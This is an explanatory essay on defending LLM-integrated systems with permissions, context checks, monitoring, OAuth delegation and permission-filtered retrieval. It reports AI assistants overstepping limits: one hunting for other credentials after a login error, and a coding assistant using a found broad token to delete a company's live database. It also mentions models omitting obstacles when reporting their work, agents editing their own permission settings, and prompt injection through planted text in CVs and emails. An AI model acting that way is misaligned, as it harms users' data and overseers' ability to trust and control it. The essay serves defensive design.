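# Permissions, context checks and monitoring as layered defences for LLM-integrated systems

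## Why a helpful assistant needs limits outside itself

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. An LLM-integrated system is software in which an LLM reads data or calls other programs on someone's behalf. Examples include mail programs that draft replies, office suites that answer questions from a company's files, and coding tools that run commands. The assistant is the model together with the software that gives it data and tools. A tool call is a request from the assistant for another program to do something, such as send an email.

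Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, explain why giving a model access to tools changes the security problem. A model that only produces text can misinform or offend people. If the same model is connected to files, mail and databases, a mistake in its text can also lead to actions outside the conversation. The same output may be harmless in a closed chatbot but dangerous in software that can write to a database.

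Builders limit LLM-integrated systems with three layers outside the model: permissions on what the assistant can reach, context checks on whether a particular disclosure or action fits the situation, and monitoring of what the assistant does. The need for these layers isn't obvious, because developers have had real success training models to behave well. Following a single request helps show what training doesn't cover.

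### One request from start to finish

An HR officer asks the assistant to write an employment reference for a departing colleague and email it to the new employer. The colleague's personnel file contains dates of employment, job title, salary, sick leave and a disciplinary note. The officer has permission to read all of it.

The software first assembles a prompt, the full text the model works from, which contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the officer's sentence. The model cannot search the personnel records itself, so it responds with a tool call, a line of text requesting the search. Ordinary code runs the search under some account's authority and adds the file to the prompt, a step that engineers call retrieval. The model then runs again on the longer prompt and drafts the letter. It issues a second tool call containing the new employer's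 address and the letter, and the code sends the email. Finally, the model writes a short message telling the officer that the reference has been sent.

The model produces only text here, and that text has no effect until code acts on it. The software can therefore refuse to carry out a call that the model proposes.

Suppose the letter mentions that the colleague was off sick for eleven weeks. The new employer then learns something the colleague could reasonably expect to stay within HR, even though nobody broke in, the officer had the right to open the file, and each program worked as its makers intended.

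### How helpfulness becomes a risk

Developers train these models to finish what people ask for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model the company released in September, describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. That persistence is much of what makes an assistant useful. But people seldom say what is off limits when they ask for something. The officer did not say to leave out the sick leave, and would not have said it to an experienced colleague either. A more detailed letter can look better when it is judged by the request alone.

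The other half of the problem is the prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The proper fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which keeps the user's text in a slot that the database engine never treats as a command. This works because the engine already handles commands and data differently. A language model doesn't, because it receives the developer's rules, the officer's sentence and the contents of the personnel file as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from that sequence.

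Prompt injection occurs when text in material the assistant reads redirects it from the user's request. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate's CV contains a sentence addressed to the model, and the model treats it as an order to approve the candidate, who never had access to the tool. Developers can train models to give priority to the proper source of instructions, mark which parts of the prompt are data, or scan for suspicious passages. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed. David C objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction built in, so a complete fix may never come. This is a judgement about the technology rather than a proof, but designers who expect a complete fix still need a plan in case none arrives.

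### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

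According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to state which one it was using for a given write. A program in this position is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its own authority to do something they have no right to do.

Much of the paper examines inadequate fixes. The compiler could have checked for the name of the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file in the directory. It could have refused to write to any file there, but some users might have had legitimate access. The rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy's solution is the capability, a kind of key that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a key for the output file, and the compiler uses that key to write the output. Users who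 have no right to write to the billing file have no key for it to give the compiler.

An assistant is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It may hold both the officer's access and that of the account the company set it up under, and it works from text that strangers wrote. Its problem is harder to fix, because the compiler ran on fixed code that an engineer could correct. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and tells designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If that would be intolerable, the designer should take tools away or not use a language model for the job.

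Taking tools away applies least privilege, the principle of giving a user or program only the access its present task needs. For the reference letter, the assistant could read one personnel file and send one email, but would have no standing access to the whole archive. David C also passes on an appealingly simple version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An assistant that reads mail from strangers would then have only the tools that the company would give to strangers. Taken strictly, this would stop an assistant from reading an outside email and checking the officer's calendar before answering it, which is a good part of what people want an assistant for. Least privilege can therefore make an assistant less useful, and somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give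 up.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but assistants also do plenty of damage without one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a separate model approves or blocks a coding assistant's commands, and lists four reasons an assistant might take a dangerous action.

An overeager assistant understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. If someone asks it to find an hour for a meeting in a full week, it might cancel another meeting to make room. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a coding assistant hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like competent problem-solving.

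An assistant can make an honest mistake about what it is touching. If two employees share a name, it may write the reference from the wrong file. Anthropic's log includes a similar case, in which a user on a shared computing cluster said "cancel my job" and the assistant tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else.

**Prompt injection.** The new employer's email asking for the reference contains a passage that steers the assistant into attaching the complete personnel file.

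A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. OpenAI has since reported on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra still drew flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour, though roughly half as many as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI appears to use "misaligned" more broadly than Anthropic does, since its alignment tests also cover whether a model stays within its authorised scope. Some of those flags may therefore reflect overeagerness rather than a goal of the model's own.

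The distinction matters because a defence against one cause can miss the others. A filter that scans incoming text for planted instructions will find nothing when an overeager assistant cancels a meeting or when it confuses two employees who share a name. All of these causes lead to an action that the software can still refuse, and Anthropic concludes that the defence in every case is to block the action. This seems right, and it is perhaps the best argument for limits outside the model, because a check at that point needs some ground for refusing the action but does not have to work out why the assistant proposed it.

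### What each layer decides

Permissions determine whether a person may access a given resource. Ordinary code can check this against a record of who may read or change what, and the result is the same whatever the model produces. Engineers call this kind of rule a deterministic control.

A context check instead assesses whether a particular use is appropriate, given the task, the recipient and the purpose. The idea has roots in the philosophical theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of its setting. Some checks are simple rules, but many require judgement, and a reviewer model that makes those judgements will sometimes be wrong.

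Monitoring means keeping a record of requests, accesses and actions, and having a person or program watch that record and step in if something should be stopped.

In the reference case, permissions let the assistant open the colleague's file, since the officer may read it, and block any file the officer may not read. They don't keep the sick leave out of the letter, because the assistant can read whatever the officer can. For a reference to a new employer, the context check allows the dates and job title but blocks the sick leave and the disciplinary note. Salary is arguable, and a sensible check would ask the officer about it. Monitoring records who asked for the letter, which file the assistant opened, what text it sent and where. If the same account sends forty references in an hour, that record may be the only way to notice, because each letter could pass the other checks. Chu (2026),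 in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes the general point that harm can come from a combination of actions that were each within the assistant's authority.

### Why better training does not replace the layers

Training does make models safer, and the case for outside limits should acknowledge this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, in realistic browsing and professional computer environments, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as making unauthorised transactions or circumventing controls. OpenAI also reports that, in an evaluation of unintended outcomes at work, such as sharing a dashboard too broadly or deleting data, Astra produced these outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

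That improvement is large but relative. Suppose, for illustration, that the older model caused a mishap in one task out of a hundred. The newer one would cause one in about nine hundred, so a company that ran ten thousand tasks a day would still have about eleven mishaps daily. In the same evaluation, extra confirmation steps and automated review prevented more mishaps, for Astra as well as for the older model.

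In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through third-party content, the model's success rate at resisting attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This cut failures by a factor of about eighteen, to roughly one in 480 attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 330 tries, and sending that many emails costs very little. This estimate is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and real attackers may be better or worse than OpenAI's automated ones.

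Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its limits to say that an absence of observed failures in such tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside signs that the model recognises when it is being evaluated. Newer models are also not better in every respect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models, released in November, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. For the HR officer, this means that the assistant's closing message is poor evidence of what happened, and a log written by ordinary code is better evidence.

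People in the field disagree about which defence to rely on most. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer, while David C wants design to concentrate on deterministic safeguards. These positions are closer than they sound, because OpenAI also uses safeguards outside the model. It has added misalignment monitoring to all external deployments of Astra that use tools, which it says takes significant computing power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, lists sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside alignment. Training mostly affects how often an assistant proposes something it shouldn't, while permissions limit how bad the result can be. Even if such proposals are rare, the risk is still serious when the assistant has access to the entire personnel archive.

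Even a model with flawless behaviour would lack some of the facts needed for the decision. Other systems must establish whether company policy allows salary in a reference, whether the colleague has agreed to it and whether the officer still works in HR, and the answers change. An officer who moved to the sales department yesterday should not be able to open the file today, but the model's earlier training cannot include that move.

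## Giving the assistant the permissions of the person it serves

When the assistant's software runs a search, it presents a credential (a password or key) that determines whether the records system turns away the officer who has moved to sales. A company can give the assistant its own account, let it use the officer's login, or have the officer give it a delegated permission, which covers part of the officer's access for a limited time.

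### Whose authority the assistant uses

A service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, is the easiest kind of account to set up. An administrator creates it once, gives it access to whatever the assistant's users might need and stores its key on the server. The assistant can then work overnight with nobody signed in, and it doesn't stop working when an employee leaves. For a job that isn't done for a particular user, such as a nightly list of unfilled vacancies, a service account that can read only the vacancies is a good choice.

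Giving the assistant a single account of its own is unsafe when people with different rights share the assistant. The account must be able to read every file that any HR officer may read, so the records system will release any of them, whoever is typing. Only the assistant's own behaviour then keeps a trainee out of the managing director's file. The assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, which held permissions its users lacked. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, describes a real example in its documentation. Its customers can sort their staff into groups that limit which projects each person sees. But according to Railway's *Access groups*, a workspace token is a key that belongs to the whole workspace rather than to a person, so the system has no group membership to check and the key opens every project. Railway tells customers to treat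 the token as equivalent to administrator access.

Deadlines are part of the appeal of reusing an existing service account. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team that has to launch a purchasing assistant quickly and gives it an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceeded the assistant's authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered supplier bank details. Reusing an account this way is an ordinary shortcut, but the case is hypothetical and can't show how often it leads to such problems.

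Letting the assistant use the officer's login removes the problem of shared rights. The records system applies the officer's limits, and the assistant loses access to personnel files on the day the officer does. This approach also takes almost no engineering. But the login also allows editing records, approving leave and looking up payslips, none of which the assistant needs to do to write a reference. The audit log is meant to record who asked for what and what the assistant did, but it shows only the officer's name, so nobody can later tell which of them opened a file. To cut the assistant off, the officer has to change the password.

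A delegated permission keeps the officer's limits and adds narrower ones. The officer might let the assistant read personnel files and send mail for the next ten minutes, but not edit anything, and could withdraw the permission without changing the password. The extra work is mostly engineering, since the records system must be able to enforce "read but not edit" and somebody has to run the service that issues the permissions. Users also have to click through consent screens. Delegation can't cover the nightly list of vacancies, because that job has no user to delegate from. For anything an assistant does at a particular person's request, though, delegation is the better default.

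### Delegation step by step

Much delegation on the web uses OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing a password. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting assistants to tools, bases its sign-in procedure on OAuth. Suppose the assistant reaches the personnel records through a server that follows the July 2026 revision of that procedure, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

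The assistant's software first contacts the records server without a credential. The server rejects the request, and its reply points the software to an authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. The reply should also list the scopes (named permissions such as "read files") that the request needs. The software then opens the authorisation server's sign-in page in the officer's browser. The officer signs in and consents there, giving the password only to that server.

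The browser returns with a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't use it, because the software must also present a secret value it generated at the start.

From then on, the software attaches the token to every request, and the records server checks it each time. The server refuses the request if the token has expired or lacks the scope for the operation. The model never needs to see the token, and nothing it writes can change what an issued token covers.

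The software must also name the server it wants to use the token with, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other, so a token for the office calendar cannot be used to access personnel records. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security requirements, this protection works only if the authorisation server supports it.

A company can add token exchange to name both the officer and the assistant in a form that the receiving system can check. The Internet Engineering Task Force published this OAuth standard in 2020 as RFC 8693, but the Model Context Protocol does not base its procedure on it. The software sends the authorisation server one token representing the officer (the subject) and another representing the assistant (the actor). The server returns a new token for a particular system, with narrower scopes if the software requested them. For the reference letter,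 the new token might name the officer as subject, the reference assistant as actor and the personnel records as recipient, allow reading only, and expire after ten minutes.

RFC 8693 distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under impersonation, the receiving system can't tell the assistant from the officer, so the audit log doesn't show which of them acted, just as with a borrowed login. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, so the records system can apply a rule to it alone, for example that no assistant may open disciplinary notes. But the actor's token, which identifies the assistant, is optional in the exchange. A company can therefore follow the standard and still end up with impersonation, so anyone judging a system should check what its tokens contain.

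Permissions are harder to enforce when a task passes through a longer chain of actors. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes agents (assistants that carry out multi-step tasks) that act for several people within one task and hand work to subagents with derived permissions. A token can list this chain, but under RFC 8693 the only actor that counts in an access decision is the current one, and earlier actors are listed only for information. If the reference assistant hands the letter to a subagent that sends mail, the mail system can refuse the subagent, but the standard gives it no way to refuse because of who handed over the job.

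A product can support the Model Context Protocol without giving the assistant the permissions of the person it serves, because the protocol makes authorisation optional. Under the protocol, servers that communicate with the assistant locally rather than over the web should also take their credentials from their environment (the settings of the machine they run on). Those credentials may well be the long-lived keys that delegation should have replaced.

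### The overlap of three sets

An assistant's effective access should be the overlap of what the user may do (U), what the assistant has been granted (G) and what the task needs (T):

E = U ∩ G ∩ T

An action goes ahead only if it is in all three sets. Using a shared service account skips the check against U, and using a borrowed login skips the checks against G and T. The officer can grant only permissions the officer has, but the check against U is still needed because U can shrink after the grant, as it does when the officer moves to sales.

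Suppose the officer works in HR and has given the assistant permission to read personnel files and send email. The task is to write a reference for one colleague.

| Action | Officer may | Assistant has the grant | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the departing colleague's file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read another employee's file | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Read the managing director's file | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
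| Correct a date in the colleague's file | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Email the letter to the new employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Email the letter to another outside address | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

Existing systems divide up part of this work. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol, explains that the authorisation server establishes who the user is and what they were granted, while the receiving server decides whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. These steps cover U and G, but no system in the procedure is responsible for working out T.

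If the model itself works out T after reading the new employer's email, a passage planted in that email can widen T. It is safer to fix T from the officer's request before the assistant reads anything else. For example, the officer could pick the colleague and the recipient from a form, and ordinary code could then limit the search tool to that colleague's file and the mail tool to that recipient's address. This works well for jobs a company does often, but much less well for a request like "sort out the paperwork for everyone who is leaving this month", where nobody can list the files and recipients in advance. The builder then has to break the job into steps with a limit for each, or accept a wide T and rely more on the other layers.

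### Excessive agency and complete mediation

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, treats giving an assistant more power than its job requires as a vulnerability in its own right, whatever causes the model to malfunction. It traces excessive agency to three sources, any of which can be enough. Excessive functionality means that the assistant's tools can do things the job doesn't need. Excessive permissions means that the credential behind a tool allows too much. Excessive autonomy means that the assistant can take high-impact actions without anyone confirming them.

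OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send them. A malicious email then causes the assistant to forward sensitive messages to an attacker. The developer could have prevented this by using a tool that only reads mail or by signing in with a read-only permission. Requiring the user to press "send" on every draft would also have helped, but only if the user read what was going out, which is a significant weakness of approval prompts in general.

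A developer can restrict a tool's functions and still leave it with too many permissions. If the "send" function is removed from a mail tool but the tool's credential can still send mail, another tool may be able to use that credential. Open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the computer, are the most likely to do so. OWASP advises developers to avoid them where possible and instead build tools that each do one thing, such as writing a file.

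OWASP also tells developers to enforce authorisation in the downstream system, the one that holds the data or carries out the action, and not to rely on the model to decide what it may do. Under the older security principle of complete mediation, every request must be checked against policy. If the software checks the officer's rights only when a conversation opens at nine, an officer who changes department at noon still has access to the files all afternoon. An instruction in the prompt such as "never open files outside HR" doesn't count as a check, because the model may fail to follow it. Logging and hourly limits on the assistant's actions don't count either, and OWASP recommends them only as ways to reduce the damage.

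### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding assistant deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which draws on posts by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the assistant was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in staging, a test copy of the software, it hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting some stored data. To do this, it used a key for Railway, the company's hosting provider, that it had found in an unrelated file. The data belonged to the live system, and the deletion took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to pick up cars.

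This was an overeager action, not the result of an attack. It resembled the case in Anthropic's incident log in which an assistant searched for other credentials after a login error. Crane wrote that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, which evidently didn't prevent the action.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, identifies the credential as a long-lived token. It was the broadest of Railway's four types, giving access to everything in an account across all its workspaces. The request was valid, so Railway's system carried it out as it would have for any script. Abdelwahab concedes that the token gave more access than the work required and that Railway's process for creating tokens hadn't made it obvious which type to pick.

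Railway already offered a narrower type of token, the project token, which its *Public API* describes as working only in one environment of one project. If the file had contained a project token for staging, Railway would have refused to delete anything in the live environment, whatever the assistant had concluded about the problem. A project token for the live environment would probably not have helped, because these tokens restrict where a program can act, not what it can do there. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread by mariocodesforfun on Railway's support forum, a customer asked whether a read-only key was available and was told that tokens inherit the user's access.

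The case also shows a gap in the intersection rule as most people would apply it. PocketOS may have thought the assistant had access to staging. But an assistant that can read files and run commands also has, in effect, whatever access the keys in those files grant, so G is much larger than what anyone deliberately granted. Anyone assessing such an assistant should search the files it can read for keys before checking its official permissions.

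Railway recovered the database. Its offsite backups had survived, although the customer's screen showed them as unavailable after the deletion. Railway then made deletions requested by a program reversible for 48 hours, as deletions from its dashboard already were. For assistants, it recommends a Model Context Protocol server where the user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects to share, and no token is stored on disk. Abdelwahab adds that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". This is an overstatement, since an assistant can still pick the wrong tool or use the right one on the wrong project.

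### Access that the user really has

Crane was entitled to delete PocketOS's database. If he had asked the assistant to clear out old storage on the live system and given it a narrow, short-lived token for that job, the assistant could still have done the same damage by guessing wrong about which storage was old, because the deletion would have been in all three sets.

The reference letter has the same gap, since the two actions the table allows are enough to disclose the sick leave. A company could narrow the gap by storing sickness records separately, under a scope that the reference-writing task doesn't include. That is worth doing where the division is obvious, but it fails when the assistant needs a fact that it shouldn't pass on, for example if it has to check leave records to get the dates of employment right.

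### How permissions pile up

Permissions tend to grow because people notice a missing one at once and rarely notice a spare one. The current Model Context Protocol procedure has this tendency built in. When a server refuses a request for lack of a scope, the software should request a new token that covers the union of the scopes it asked for before (S) and the ones it now needs (C):

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ Cₙ

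If an assistant holds the union of all the permissions it has been granted, it never loses any. If the officer's assistant reads personnel files on Monday, edits the calendar on Tuesday and books travel on Wednesday, it may still hold all of these permissions on Thursday while it summarises a newsletter. Keeping earlier permissions makes sense within a task, which would stall if each new permission cancelled the last. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that assistants' tasks can run for a long time, span several systems and need more privileges as new information turns up. But keeping permissions from one task to the next defeats least privilege, which a builder can avoid by starting each new task with no permissions.

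The starting set can be too large as well. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the protocol, that list is meant to contain only the minimum, but whoever runs the server has to keep it that way.

A short-lived token doesn't always mean short-lived access. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the software can use to get new access tokens without involving the user. An assistant with a ten-minute access token and a refresh token that lasts a year has access for a year. An assistant can also keep access to tools it no longer needs. OWASP describes one that developers tried and then replaced with a better alternative, but that the assistant could still call.

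### Reviewing and revoking them

A useful review starts with a list of every credential the assistant can use, including keys in files. Each entry needs a purpose, an expiry date and a person who answers for it, whom Bradshaw calls a "named sponsor". The reviewer can then compare each credential's scopes with the audit log and remove those the assistant doesn't use. If the reference assistant has had permission to edit records for three months and has never edited one, it can lose that permission without affecting anyone's work. Some events should also trigger an immediate review, such as a user changing jobs or a developer adding a tool.

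The pace of the review matters too, because people may evade a slow review, and then it protects nothing. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, conducted with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations made two-week experiments wait a month for approval, and some teams stopped asking for it. The AWS report advises companies to begin with human approval, widen an agent's autonomy once it has proved reliable and keep the option of narrowing it again. The evidence is limited to interviews, and AWS sells services of this kind.

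Revoking access often doesn't take effect immediately. Cancelling a refresh token stops the assistant from getting new access tokens, but one it already has may keep working until it expires, because many receiving systems check only the token's signature and expiry date, not whether the authorisation server has revoked it. If the officer leaves HR at 10:05 and the assistant received a one-hour token at 10:00, it may be able to read personnel files until 11:00. A shorter token lifetime shrinks that window, as does checking the token with the authorisation server on every call, though the check adds some delay.

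A long-lived key works until its owner replaces it, whereas a ten-minute token expires before most people hear that it was stolen. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker broke into Railway in October 2026 and obtained and decrypted customers' variables from up to about 100,000 workspaces, at most 1.85% of the total. Variables are settings, and developers commonly keep keys to other services in them. Removing the attacker from Railway doesn't disable any keys copied from those variables.

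The assistant must also be unable to change its own permissions. Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026), in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*, point out that some general-purpose agent software can edit the settings that control its own tools and permissions. An assistant running on such software could alter the limits meant to constrain it, perhaps only because a limit blocked its task. They argue for a separate boundary around those settings. In practice, the list of granted permissions should be kept in a system the assistant has no credentials for.

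### Official guidance on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has finished its general guidance on tokens, but its work on agents is still at an earlier stage. On 15 September, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper, published in February, for a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November NIST talk on next steps. In October, NIST also published a set of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

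NIST expects the standards to evolve for agents, but thinks companies can already issue tokens with tight scopes and a named recipient. It also warns that moving to modern authorisation systems doesn't automatically end overly broad access. At PocketOS, for example, the assistant found a broad token even though the hosting provider offered a narrower one.

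## Applying those permissions to documents and trained models

For the reference letter, the officer names a colleague and the software opens one file. But if the officer asks "how much notice do we give staff on fixed-term contracts?", the answer could be in any of thousands of documents. The assistant has to search for it, so the company has to apply the officer's permissions to the whole collection. If the company trains a model on its documents, the model retains some of their contents, and the company can't protect those contents by blocking access to a file.

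### How an assistant searches a collection

A common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a collection and adds them to the model's prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the process from the source documents to the final response. Ahead of time, the software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near passages with similar meanings. When the officer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the nearest passages and puts them in the prompt. The model then writes its answer from them.

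This ranking takes no account of who is asking. If a trainee asks what the managing director earns, the most relevant passage is the one the trainee may not read. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a formula. For a question q and a user u, the search should return only

{d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where d is a document, θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the company's permission policy. Ordinary search applies only the first half. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, retrieval without a permission check leaked data between tenants (customers or departments that share one system) in 98% to 100% of probes. Ordinary questions may cause fewer leaks than test queries do, but nothing in the search itself prevents them.

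### Where to put the permission check

A builder can put the permission check in the database query, so that the search considers only permitted documents. The software can also search everything and discard forbidden passages before they reach the prompt. Alternatively, the builder can include the forbidden text in the prompt with a rule about who may know it, and rely on the model to apply the rule. Finally, the software can check the finished answer for forbidden information.

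OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, documentation for an open-source permissions system, describes two ways to filter documents after a search. The software can check each retrieved document against the user's permissions, or it can request a list of every document the user may read and keep only the search results on that list. Both methods pass the model only documents the user may read.

Filtering after the search can leave too little to answer from. If a user may read a share p of the collection and the search fetches k documents, about kp of them survive on average, assuming that permission has nothing to do with relevance. The chance that none survives is (1 − p)ᵏ. For a search that fetches ten documents:

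| Share the user may read | Documents left on average | Chance that none is left | Documents to fetch for ten to survive on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 20% | 2 | 11% | 50 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 200 |

Filtering inside the query returns ten permitted documents in every row, as long as ten relevant ones exist. Real collections will differ from these figures in both directions. HR officers mostly ask about HR documents, which they are allowed to read, so more of their results will remain after filtering. A trainee who asks about the managing director's pay may have every result removed.

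Arceo and Narsing describe the same trade-off. When the database can filter during the search, users find every relevant document they are allowed to read, regardless of the collection's size. Filtering after the search also keeps forbidden text out of the prompt, but as the collection grows, other tenants' documents crowd useful ones out of the results.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more critical of late filtering in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences. They cite a study by Rohith Namboothiri in which fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of basic queries. This seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing, but they and Namboothiri may have counted different things. If a user may read a fifth of the collection, a search for ten documents will almost always fetch at least one forbidden document. Even if the filter then removes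 it, its text can end up in a log or a cache, and the filter has to work every time. This is a reason to prefer the early check even where late filtering keeps forbidden text from the model.

### What the database test found

The survey's best-known figure for early filtering comes from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which compared two designs using 50,000 documents divided among 20 tenants. Over 1,000 queries, leakage between tenants was 0.2% when the system searched first and applied permissions in application code, and zero when a single database query combined the search with the permission conditions.

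The 0.2% leak rate comes from bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri simulated, not from real companies, and it amounts to two queries. Zero leaks in 1,000 independent queries would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the count alone doesn't show that the second design is safer. The better argument is that a database which applies the rule to every row never returns a forbidden row to the application, so a bug further along can't leak it.

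That argument holds only if nobody can leave the rule out. The paper's query includes the tenant and the permitted users as search conditions, which a programmer could forget to add to the next query. PostgreSQL, the database in the test, also offers row-level security, which attaches the rule to the table so that it applies to later queries. The rule still depends on who the user is, so if the assistant connects through one shared account, the software must pass on the officer's identity. It should also not connect as the table's owner, because PostgreSQL exempts the owner from the rule by default.

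With early filtering, the typical time for a search restricted by tenant and category fell from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds in this test. But the test collection was small, at 50,000 documents, and Budigi and Sirigiri recommend splitting very large collections across several systems, which brings back some of the coordination that a single query avoids.

### When the permission labels are wrong

An early filter depends on labels that record who may read each document. Liu and colleagues found that their filter kept unauthorised documents out when all the labels were present. When 12.5% of labels were missing and the system allowed access by default, it copied text word for word from protected documents in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Builders can prevent this by blocking unlabelled documents, but users will then lose access to some documents they are entitled to read until someone labels them.

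Refusing unlabelled documents doesn't help when a label is present but wrong. The survey reports that some defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are corrupted at random, citing Thornton's *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (2026). Thornton studied systems that combine ordinary search with a knowledge graph, a map of links between people, projects and documents, so the 5% to 10% figure shouldn't be read as a general threshold for RAG. In these systems, a search can start from a permitted passage and follow a link into a sensitive part of the graph, causing leaks that don't occur with ordinary search alone. The lesson for builders who use a graph is to check permission again at every link, not just for the first passage.

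Correct labels can also go out of date. If a company copies access lists into its search index once a night, an employee who changes roles keeps their old search permissions until the next day. Complete mediation applies to text already in the prompt, so Arceo and Narsing recommend checking authorisation again at each turn of a conversation. They also recommend running the search and tools on the company's server, since a user could alter software on their own computer to skip the check.

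### Why a check on the answer comes too late

A filter on the finished answer runs after the model has read the forbidden text, and the model can reword that text in many ways. For example, a rule that blocks the phrase "eleven weeks' sick leave" won't catch "away for most of the spring".

Liu and colleagues tested an output filter designed to stop copying by removing passages that matched the wording of protected documents. It reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero. But when a tester could adapt each query to the previous answer, three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, compared with 3.3% after a single query. A test that asks each question once would therefore have made the filter look much more effective. A company that needs to keep the facts secret has to keep them out of the prompt.

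Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, trained a small model to filter out car engineers' questions that were too confidential to send to an outside language model. The filter caught 74.35% of a test set of 101 confidential questions with project names and 90 without. It caught 100 of the 101 questions with names (99.01%), which leaves about 42 of the 90 without, or fewer than half. The survey mistakenly reports 74.35% as the rate for questions without project names.

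The task is hard for people too. A human expert caught 76.44% of the confidential questions in the mixed set. The filter blocked only about three of the 103 harmless questions, so it caused little inconvenience. The filter would be a useful extra check, but a company couldn't rely on it to keep a project secret. The test didn't cover decisions about who may read a document, because the filter didn't make them.

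### Asking a model to enforce permissions

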